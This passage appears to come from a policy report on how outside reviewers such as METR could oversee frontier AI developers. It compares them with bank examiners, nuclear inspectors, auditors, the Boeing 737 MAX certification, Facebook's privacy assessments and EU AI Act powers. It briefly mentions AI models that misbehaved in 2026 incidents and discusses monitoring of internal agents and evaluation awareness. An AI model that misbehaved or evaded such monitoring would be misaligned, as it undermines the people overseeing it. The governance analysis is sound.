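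### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who talk to a reviewer may risk their jobs. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. The organisation was reportedly METR. OpenAI says the researchers violated its rules for handling such information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The researchers have denied misconduct.

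An outsider who doesn't know what they shared can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting a valuable secret or punishing a useful disclosure. A company that gives METR some of its files has not given its employees permission to hand over the rest, and a reviewer that accepted unauthorised material would soon lose its other clients' trust.

The dismissals may still affect later reviews. METR relied on interviews at Anthropic, and people in interviews often mention things that no document contains. An OpenAI employee who isn't sure which subjects are permitted now has good reason to say much less than is allowed, and the reviewer would have no way of knowing what the employee had left out.

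American intelligence officers face prison if they give secrets to an unauthorised person, but the law lets them take an urgent concern to the congressional intelligence committees, normally through an inspector general, even if it involves classified material. METR has no comparable legal status as a recipient of OpenAI employees' concerns. What an employee may safely tell it depends largely on the terms the two organisations negotiated, which the employee may never have seen.

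## How do release dates and competitors shorten a review?

Reading files and interviewing staff takes time, and a company with a launch planned may not want to give a reviewer much of it. Governments also rush important work. The rush to produce the 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons is well documented because Senate staff later asked the analysts how it had affected their work.

### Three weeks in 2002

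Senators began asking for the estimate on 9 September 2002, during the debate over military action against Iraq. The agencies finished it by 1 October, and Congress voted to authorise force about ten days later. An official told Senate staff that the CIA's congressional office had agreed the October date with the intelligence committee, but neither the office nor the committee had any record of this, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2004), in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*.

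An Energy Department analyst said that the process normally took four to six months and that a good deal of scientific debate never happened. At least one dissent was not recorded. A State Department analyst disagreed with the judgment that Iraq was developing a drone probably meant to deliver biological weapons, but did not join the Air Force's footnote on the subject, and thought this was probably because of the speed of the process.

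Caveats also disappeared. A CIA nuclear analyst regretted that the text described Iraq, without qualification, as vigorously pursuing uranium from Africa. The key judgments stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but a CIA chemical weapons analyst would have preferred "we judge that". They also stated that Iraq had rebuilt its chemical industry primarily for weapons, which the same analyst did not believe.

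Most of the analysts thought more time would not have changed their main judgments. Much of the text came from papers the agencies had already agreed on, and the estimate included the Energy Department's doubts about the aluminium tubes. The Senate committee concluded that the short schedule had caused none of the fundamental flaws.

This is probably right about the analysts' beliefs, which were older than the deadline. But months of argument might still have changed those beliefs, since another Energy Department analyst thought more time might have brought out contradictory evidence. The hurry clearly made the estimate sound more certain than its authors were. Losing qualifiers in this way could also be serious in a safety plan, where leaving out the word "plausible" can hide that a company may have crossed its own threshold.

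### Who sets the date

The analysts in 2002 did not choose their deadline and earned nothing by meeting it. Congress would probably have voted without the estimate, so a late one would have been of little use. An AI company chooses its own launch date and can delay it if the reviewer needs another month.

Delaying a release costs money, and it costs more when models become obsolete faster. A four-week delay uses up about 8% of a one-year lead over competitors, and 40% of a ten-week lead. A company can reduce the loss by letting reviewers work while its staff prepare the launch, but then it has to give the reviewers a nearly finished model early.

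Some of the lost revenue also goes to competitors, because an AI developer's customers may sign up with another company during a delay. The CIA loses no customers if an estimate takes another month. If every developer waited equally long, none would fall behind the others, but no company can arrange this alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field.

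### How long reviewers have had

In February 2025, METR received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release. That April it tested o3 and o4-mini, and complained that it did so "in a relatively short time". According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

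Hurried tests of a model's capabilities tend to err in the company's favour. A tester who runs out of time has usually missed something the model can do, so the model looks less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in what The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* describes as a limited time window. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A few more weeks with the same tests might not have narrowed that range much, because METR's tasks were no longer hard enough. Faster releases also leave reviewers less time between models to build harder tests.

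METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, thirteen days before the public launch. But *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had asked OpenAI to begin with a limited preview. The interval is therefore weak evidence of how much time OpenAI would have allowed on its own.

Reviews of whole risk reports take longer than model tests. These are the intervals for METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026:

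| Anthropic's document | Published | METR's review | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February | 12 March | 4 weeks |
| February risk report, automated research | February | 8 May | at least 9 weeks |
| August risk report, misalignment | 14 August | 20 October | 10 weeks |
| August risk report, automated research | 14 August | 5 November | 12 weeks |

The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so METR's verdict on automated research came 16 weeks after the situation it described. Anthropic published the report a month into that period. By November, METR had tested and reported on a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

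Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks that autumn, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. At that pace, a developer would release nine models in 16 weeks. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because new models are often close relatives of earlier ones, and METR's review was part of a much larger investigation. METR finished its review of the Opus 4.6 report in a month, but even that is longer than the average gap between Google's releases, so a full review of every model before launch would require faster reviews or less frequent launches.

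### Reviewing the company on a schedule

The proposed alternative is to review the company at regular intervals, regardless of its release dates. METR (2025) announced a plan to periodically assess each company "as an entity" and combine the assessments into public reports on the whole industry. For the first exercise, a pilot covering four companies, METR set an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

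A schedule of this kind removes the conflict with the launch date because no product has to wait for the report. It also covers models the company may never sell. A review before launch comes too late for these, because staff may have used a model for months to write code or run experiments before the public hears of it. METR had already argued in 2025 that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough by itself to manage risk.

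Safeguards can also fail between launches. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, had a gap that nobody noticed for eleven months. A quarterly reviewer would have had at least three chances to find it, but might not have looked in the right place.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous assessment by outsiders with employee-like access, detailed public reports at least once a quarter, and a clear route for escalating serious concerns. The assessors would study at least how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. Continuous access prevents a company from waiting until the reviewers leave to start something risky.

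In 2002, U.S. intelligence agencies had produced no comprehensive assessment of Iraq's weapons since December 2000, and the Senate committee concluded that they should have started an estimate before senators asked for one. If analysts had already had a recent estimate, they could have spent the three weeks updating and arguing about it.

Reviewing on a fixed schedule gives reviewers less influence over individual launches. At Google's autumn pace, a developer would release about seven models between quarterly reports. If one of them was much more capable than its predecessors, the public might have been using it for weeks before the reviewers' findings appeared. A company could fix this by agreeing that any model well beyond the abilities covered in the last assessment must have its own review before release. It would then need a measure of "well beyond" that it could not easily game, and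 it would again have to wait for a reviewer before launching a valuable model.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Competition can weaken safety checks even when the law requires them, as it did in aviation. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle jet with more efficient engines. Boeing responded in 2011 with the 737 MAX, which put larger engines on a design from the 1960s. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

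The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the Democratic majority's staff and published in September 2020, devotes a chapter to production pressure, including a countdown clock that Boeing's managers kept for the programme. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* says the committee blamed Boeing for rushing the plane because of competition with Airbus. The committee also described a contract in which Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX, so Boeing would lose money if the safety regulator required that training.

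The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), delegated many of the checks to selected Boeing employees, who acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. This practice is common in aircraft manufacturing, partly because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

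The survey was not only about the MAX, and an engineer who feels pressure may still refuse to approve an unsafe part. But the committee found that the system had failed on MCAS itself. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a July 2020 letter, the House Transportation Committee (2020) called problems with delegation a key contributing factor in both crashes. FAA managers also sided with Boeing on some questions against the advice of their own specialists.

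Lack of time can't explain much of what went wrong in the review of the Boeing 737 MAX. More than five years passed between Boeing's decision to build the plane and its certification in 2017. Competition did harm mainly by making certain findings expensive for Boeing, above all any that would have required extra pilot training. A longer review of an AI model would not help much either if everyone involved knew which finding the company could not accept.

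Boeing also had a strong interest in avoiding a disaster. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after the second crash, and the grounding cost the company billions of dollars, far more than the simulator training would have. But the training was a certain and immediate expense, while a crash seemed remote. An AI company under pressure from a competitor could make the same mistake.

Outside reviewers of AI have one advantage over Boeing's delegated staff, in that the company they review doesn't pay their salaries. The AI company's own employees, who run most of the tests that a safety plan relies on, are more like that staff. A reviewer could survey those employees confidentially about schedule pressure, as Boeing did, and would need very little access to secret technology.

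### Companies that waited

Some AI companies have slowed down by choice. Cotra notes that after models misbehaved in a series of incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to improve safety.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, moved from November to January. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard for security and alignment, and wrote that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

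Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If so, competition does not make caution impossible. Investors did not obviously punish the pause either, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it was announced (Parekh, 2026, *AI*, citing Reuters), although a single morning's price doesn't show how investors judged the delay apart from everything else in Amodei's essay.

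The delay is weaker evidence about release dates, because it postponed the training of a future model and left every current product on sale. It will hurt Anthropic mostly later, when that model would have been ready. Holding back a finished model that customers are waiting for would be harder.

Amodei also announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this waiting period far too short. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay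 is longer than a single wait because the wait repeats with each new generation of models, but it stays small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

A waiting period could also give reviewers time with a model before the company uses it to help develop the next one. METR's fastest review in the table took twice as long as a 14-day wait, while a 90-day wait would have been long enough for the 12-week review. But the commitment restricts only what Anthropic does with the model, and doesn't require the company to let anyone else examine it during the wait or to extend the wait if a reviewer finds a problem.

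Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment and can also shorten or drop it if a competitor gets ahead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had already raised this problem. He told Fortune (2026) that the summer's slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A reviewer can plan around a delay only if the company commits to it before knowing what its competitors will do.

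## What powers does the law give bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and auditors?

Reviewers of American banks and nuclear plants get their powers from statutes and regulations, so the banks and plants can't withdraw those powers the way a company can withdraw a promise to wait for its reviewers or to open its files to them.

Legal standing consists of six powers, and a reviewer can have some without the others. The powers to enter the premises, obtain records and question staff determine how much a reviewer can learn. The power to stay despite the company's objection protects the review while it is under way. The powers to report to someone with authority over the company and to compel a response determine whether the findings lead to anything. A response can range from a written answer to closing a line of business.

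### Bank examiners

Banks with a federal charter answer to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury. Under the U.S. Code section *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*, the Comptroller appoints examiners, who must examine every national bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. An examiner can look into all the bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath, and must give the Comptroller a full and detailed report. At the largest banks, examiners work on site all year.

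A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. The Comptroller sets their pay, which comes from fees the OCC charges all the banks it supervises. This resembles the central pool in the Gujarat experiment, where factories could not reward a lenient auditor.

An examiner who finds something wrong relies on the agency to force a change. The agency's main powers are in section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, quoted in the Federal Register (2026). If a bank is engaging in an "unsafe or unsound practice", or is about to, the agency can order it to stop. The bank normally gets a hearing first, but the agency can issue a temporary order if the practice is likely to ruin the bank in the meantime. Reckless conduct can bring a fine of up to $25,000 a day in the statute's original figures, subject to further conditions. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can also withdraw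 its guarantee of a bank's deposits, which few banks could survive.

Bank examiners usually write up a problem as a "matter requiring attention", which the bank has to address. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a rule restricting this tool. Since 2 November their examiners have been able to use it only for violations of banking law, or for imprudent practices that have materially harmed the bank's finances or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the deposit insurance fund. Examiners can still make "supervisory observations" about lesser weaknesses, but the bank decides whether to act on them and its managers don't have to show them to the board, according to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve, which supervises other banks, did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to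 Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices* (2026).

Opponents of the new limits told the agencies that poor policies and procedures are often the first sign of financial trouble. The agencies answered that this did not match their experience. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the limits because they could obstruct oversight of the risks AI creates for banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. A government can narrow the powers it gives reviewers, and here it did so without changing the statute.

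The new definition of an unsafe practice would also work badly for AI. The OCC explains that harm must be likely if the practice continues, not merely possible. In the invented release decision, a 1% chance of catastrophe was more than twice society's break-even point, but it would not count as likely. An AI regulator with this definition could not have stopped the release.

### Resident nuclear inspectors

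The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. Its access rule, reprinted in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*, requires the operator to give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Inspectors must still show identification and follow the plant's security and radiation precautions. Employees and contractors may not tell others at the plant that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

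This last provision lets the inspector see the plant as it normally runs, and addresses the same problem as evaluation awareness in AI models.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the operator to provide the inspector with an office, subject to the NRC's approval, while the NRC supplies the furniture, stationery and communications equipment. The suggested size is 250 square feet, and the inspector must be able to work there without others watching or listening. These arrangements keep the inspector from depending on the plant for everyday needs.

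The NRC said it added the phrase about regular employees on the recommendation of people who commented on the draft, to emphasise that inspectors would have access equivalent to employees'. The wording did not prevent arguments. In October 1979, the company that ran the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin wrote that an inspector had questioned its access procedures. The NRC held that inspectors must have immediate access without an escort, except in certain areas. As the regulator, it could say what its own rule meant, whereas a reviewer working under a contract might have had to negotiate.

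Inspectors can obtain the records of licensed activities and speak to workers in private, and the Commission can summon witnesses to testify under oath. The Commission can also require a written reply to a notice of violation, impose fines, and change, suspend or revoke the plant's licence. It can make an order take effect immediately, before the operator has had a hearing, if that is necessary for safety. The operator can't run the reactor without the licence, so the Commission has a good deal of influence even when it issues no order.

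### Financial auditors

Financial auditors, whom companies choose and pay, have much weaker powers than bank examiners or nuclear inspectors. American law gives the auditor of a listed company no general right to enter its offices or seize its books. But the company has to file audited accounts every year. If it withholds important records, the auditor can refuse to give an opinion, and the company can't meet its obligations to investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also makes it illegal for directors and officers to coerce or deliberately mislead an auditor.

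Britain's Companies Act 2006 gives auditors a right of access to a company's books at all times and the power to require its staff to explain the books. An employee who knowingly gives a misleading answer commits a crime.

An auditor can't stop a company from doing something dangerous, but section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act gives the auditor a way to get certain findings to the government. An auditor who learns of a probable illegal act must tell management and make sure the audit committee knows. If the act has a material effect on the accounts and the company doesn't deal with it properly, the auditor may have to report this to the full board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC, whether or not it resigns. Investors can't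 sue the auditor over what that report contains.

Auditors have rarely sent such reports, perhaps because companies fix problems to avoid one or because auditors are reluctant to conclude that a client has broken the law. We can't tell which from the small number of reports. But the procedure shows that a reviewer hired by the company can still have a legal duty to report it to a regulator.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline firms that audit listed companies, so an auditor risks discipline for being too lenient.

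| Power | Bank examiner | Resident nuclear inspector | Auditor of a US listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | Yes, as often as the supervisor thinks necessary | Yes, immediately, with an office at the plant | By agreement |
| Obtain records | Yes, on all the bank's affairs | Yes, on licensed activities | By agreement, but can refuse an opinion without them |
| Question staff | Yes, under oath | Yes, in private | By agreement, but managers may not mislead the auditor |
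| Stay despite the company's objection | Yes | Yes | No, but the company must hire another auditor and disclose the change |
| Report to someone with authority | Yes, to the supervisor | Yes, to the Commission | To the audit committee, and to the SEC about some illegal acts |
| Compel a response | Through the supervisor's orders and fines | Through the Commission's orders, fines and control of the licence | No, but can withhold a favourable opinion |

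### Is METR's team like resident bank examiners?

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access. In the passage SE Gyges quotes, Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since regulatory "supervisors" sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic began doing this in October, when it gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

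The comparison is accurate about where the reviewers work and broadly accurate about what they can see. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand an AI company's systems as well as the company does. Examiners work inside large banks for the same reason. The phrase "employee-like access" is closer to the nuclear rule than to anything in the banking statute. One practical difference is that METR's team uses equipment from the company it is reviewing, while the NRC brings its own.

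METR can also publish its findings, which bank examiners cannot do. Examination reports are confidential, so depositors seldom learn what examiners think of their bank. METR's November assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted, but ordinary bank supervision produces no public equivalent.

Bank examiners have legal authority that METR lacks. Anthropic invited METR to review it, whereas Congress requires national banks to submit to examination, and a bank that refused the OCC would be breaking the law. An AI company can accept one reviewer and turn down another. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

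So METR has no secure tenure. It also can't make Anthropic change anything. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, made this criticism to CNBC, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). She noted that bank supervisors can tell a bank to give up a business, limit its growth, force changes in management and, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators in Amodei's proposal can investigate and report but have no legal power to stop a model's training or release. Hill thought that if an AI company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, they look a lot like an internal compliance department.

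This is right about enforcement but undervalues publication. METR has published its disagreements several times, which a compliance department does not normally do when it disagrees with its employer. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW has tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, described a more modest role for evaluators in the same article. He said they have no veto but can document a risk the developer has missed, so that the developer at least has to make an informed decision before release.

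Gyges goes further than Hill and calls the analogy a malicious lie meant to sabotage regulation. The quoted passage does not support an accusation that strong. Amodei gave the evaluators the job of verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment, and did not say they could give orders. Gyges also exaggerates the contrast by writing that bank regulators will send bank employees to prison, which only a court can do. But readers who hear that a company has something like bank supervisors may reasonably assume that somebody can overrule its managers, and Amodei does not correct that impression in the passage.

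Gyges makes a stronger point about staff numbers. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Rules on conflicts of interest differ too. Federal law makes it a crime for bank examiners to accept gifts, or most kinds of loan, from banks they examine. Gyges values METR's free use of the companies' AI models at millions of dollars. METR needs some of this access to do the reviews, much as an examiner needs a desk at the bank, but no outside authority sets a limit on it.

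METR is more like a financial auditor than a bank examiner, because Anthropic chose it and could replace it. But a listed company that dismisses its auditor has to hire another, and the law doesn't require Anthropic to find a new reviewer if it drops METR.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners with every power in the table can still fail to prevent a disaster. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. It had a state charter, so its federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve, which has the same section 8 powers over such banks as the OCC does over national banks.

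Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's board and managers first. It also found that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and did not do enough to make the bank fix the weaknesses they identified.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as comparable banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Its most dangerous weakness was that rising interest rates reduced the value of the long-term bonds it had bought with customers' deposits. According to the review, examiners saw deficiencies in how the bank managed this risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about it until November 2022. They were planning to downgrade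 the bank's rating on interest rate risk when it failed. Supervisors had also spent more than seven months drafting an informal agreement to make the bank improve its risk management, but never delivered it.

The examiners could enter the bank, read its records and question its managers, and the bank couldn't dismiss them, but they lacked urgency. *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank* (Zahn, 2023) quotes Barr as saying that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". Barr partly blamed the Federal Reserve's own leadership. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* (bankregblog) notes that one of the main conclusions of the Federal Reserve's review was that a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards and hindered effective supervision.

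In March 2026 Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, called Silicon Valley Bank's collapse "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management", according to Schroeder (2026), in *Fed’s Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*. She draws a different lesson from Barr because she thinks supervisors were distracted from the central financial risks. In their 2026 rule, the OCC and FDIC likewise cited the bank's failure as a reason to focus on material financial risks.

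The 31 findings are consistent with both accounts. They might show that supervisors were too timid to enforce what they found, or that supervisors raised so many issues that the bank did not deal with the one most likely to destroy it. The delays over interest rate risk favour Barr's account. Examiners had noticed the problem for years but did not make it a finding until late 2022, even though it was the kind of financial risk that Bowman wants them to concentrate on. A shorter list of findings would not have helped if they had still waited that long to include it.

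An AI company's safety reviewer could make the same mistake. If METR lists weaknesses in Anthropic's arguments over several reports, and nobody says which must be fixed before the next model, the company can fix the easy ones and leave the rest. The bank's supervisors had the authority to set a deadline but did not use it in time, whereas METR would have to persuade Anthropic to accept one.

The Federal Reserve has since commissioned an outside review of itself, and Bowman hired a firm to conduct it. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes Barr's work as a quick internal review with limited scope. In June, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted a letter to Bowman alleging that the firm had a significant conflict of interest, partly because it had published a report on bank supervision in April. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be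 apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* adds that the firm had used the services of Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve during part of the period under review.

In July a second letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee asked the Federal Reserve's inspector general to examine whether the new review broke any rules or wasted public money. By then the contractor had asked for more time and new terms, according to a Politico report cited in the letter. A government agency that picks its own reviewer faces much the same suspicion as an AI company that does, though none of this shows that the contractor's conclusions will be wrong.

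### Facebook's privacy assessor

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, tried to supervise Facebook without sending in its own examiners. In 2011, it settled a complaint about how the company handled users' data. The resulting order, which became final in August 2012, required Facebook to have an outside assessor examine its privacy practices every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. The FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, according to the Daily Herald.

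PwC's report for February 2015 to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users, according to EPIC (2018), an American privacy group that obtained a redacted copy. By then the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the personal data of 87 million Facebook users. Facebook had known for much of those two years that the consultancy had obtained data improperly. The public version of the report does not make clear whether Facebook told PwC this.

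If Facebook did not tell PwC about the harvesting, PwC had no way to find out what the company knew. If Facebook did tell PwC, then PwC either thought the harvesting was irrelevant to its opinion or gave it too little weight. The harvesting also began before the period PwC was examining, so PwC might have been right about the controls in place during that period. Even so, a user who took its opinion as assurance that no outsider had misused Facebook data would have been badly misled.

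The FTC received at least one useful warning. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* describes a caveat in PwC's first assessment of Facebook, which reached the agency in 2013. Facebook required phone manufacturers and other device makers to be certified before they could use its data, but it gave PwC little evidence that it checked their statements. PwC still gave a favourable verdict, as it did in the next two assessments. According to EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*, the FTC did not charge Facebook with any violation of the order between 2012 and 2018, despite many complaints.

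Facebook's assessor had a legal mandate, Facebook could not simply cancel the reviews, and the findings went to the FTC, which could act on them. But Facebook picked the assessor and supplied much of the evidence, and the FTC did little with the reports. William Kovacic, a former Republican member of the FTC, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

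The FTC changed the terms when it settled with Facebook again in July 2019 and fined the company $5 billion. The new order let the FTC approve and remove the assessor and barred Facebook from misleading the assessor. Assessors had to gather their own facts and run their own tests rather than rely mainly on what Facebook's managers told them, and they had to report every quarter to a committee of independent directors. These changes deal with who controls the assessor and where the evidence comes from, but an order can't ensure that the FTC reads the assessor's caveats carefully and follows them up.

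The PwC verdicts illustrate the risk of asking narrow questions when assessing AI companies. If an assessor asks only whether a developer's monitoring works as the developer describes, the truthful answer can be yes even if the monitoring misses the most dangerous behaviour.

### When a regulator orders the review and the firm pays

Britain has an arrangement that falls between a government examiner and a private assessor. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a financial regulator can require a firm to pay for a report by a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The regulator decides what the report must cover. It can appoint the reviewer itself or let the firm hire one that the regulator has nominated or approved.

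The firm must give the skilled person reasonable help, including access to its records and staff. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two main regulators, requires a firm that hires a skilled person to let them, under the contract, speak to the FCA and give it their findings. The firm therefore can't use a confidentiality clause to keep bad findings from the FCA. It also can't end the review by dismissing the skilled person, because it would still have to give the FCA a report.

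The reviewed firm pays for the skilled persons' work, as Boeing pays for the work of its delegated engineers. But skilled persons are not the firm's employees, and the regulator controls their assignment. They may still hope for other work from the firm or its competitors, so the regulator has to check for conflicts of interest.

This model would suit a government that wants to review AI safety plans but employs too few people who understand them. A regulator could choose the questions, order a developer to pay for a review by METR or Apollo Research, and receive the full report. The reviewer could rely on the regulator's legal powers and would not need permanent ones of its own. METR declines payment from AI companies, so it might want the money to go through the regulator.

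A regulator that orders an outside review may not publish the full report, as happened with the Royal Bank of Scotland. In 2014 the FCA required the bank to commission a skilled person's report on how its Global Restructuring Group had treated small businesses in financial difficulty. The consultancy Promontory delivered the report in 2016 and found widespread mistreatment. The FCA published summaries but not the full text, citing legal limits on disclosure. The House of Commons Treasury Committee obtained a copy and published it in February 2018.

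That July the FCA announced that it could not discipline the bank or its managers over the affair, because most commercial lending was outside its remit. It had still been able to order an investigation.

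## Which legal powers do reviewers of AI developers have today?

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to appoint independent experts to test a company's AI model without the company's consent. This is the nearest equivalent, for AI developers, to Britain's skilled persons. In most other places a reviewer gets only what the developer agrees to give.

A government can have wide legal powers to inspect an AI developer without giving any to private reviewers such as METR. Those reviewers would then have only the rights set out in their contracts with the developer.

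### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known in the Act as models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly to delay the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment software. The amendments did not change the date when enforcement began for general-purpose models.

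Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can ask for source code and for access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means. The Commission's request must include its purpose, a deadline and the fine for refusing.

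The Commission can give this work to experts, who must have relevant expertise and be independent of every AI developer. Some may come from the Act's scientific panel, a group of outside specialists who advise the Commission. A developer could dispute whether METR's staff qualify, because METR uses developers' models free of charge.

Under Article 90, the panel can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Such an alert is one of the grounds for an evaluation under Article 92. The panel does not need the developer's consent to send one, whereas Team B's sponsors had to wait for the director of central intelligence to agree to their review. The Commission can, however, decide not to act on the alert.

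If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access to the model.

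The Act's articles on general-purpose models give the Commission no right to enter a developer's offices, as a nuclear inspector can enter a facility, and no right to question employees under oath. The Commission can ask a developer about its internal testing and safeguards in what the Act calls a structured dialogue. A bank examiner who suspected that a manager's written answers were incomplete could question the manager's staff, but the Commission's experts would mostly have to send another request.

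The rules also apply only once a model reaches the European market, so a developer that uses a model only internally can fall outside them. METR's 2026 investigations were largely about models used this way.

### The Code of Practice

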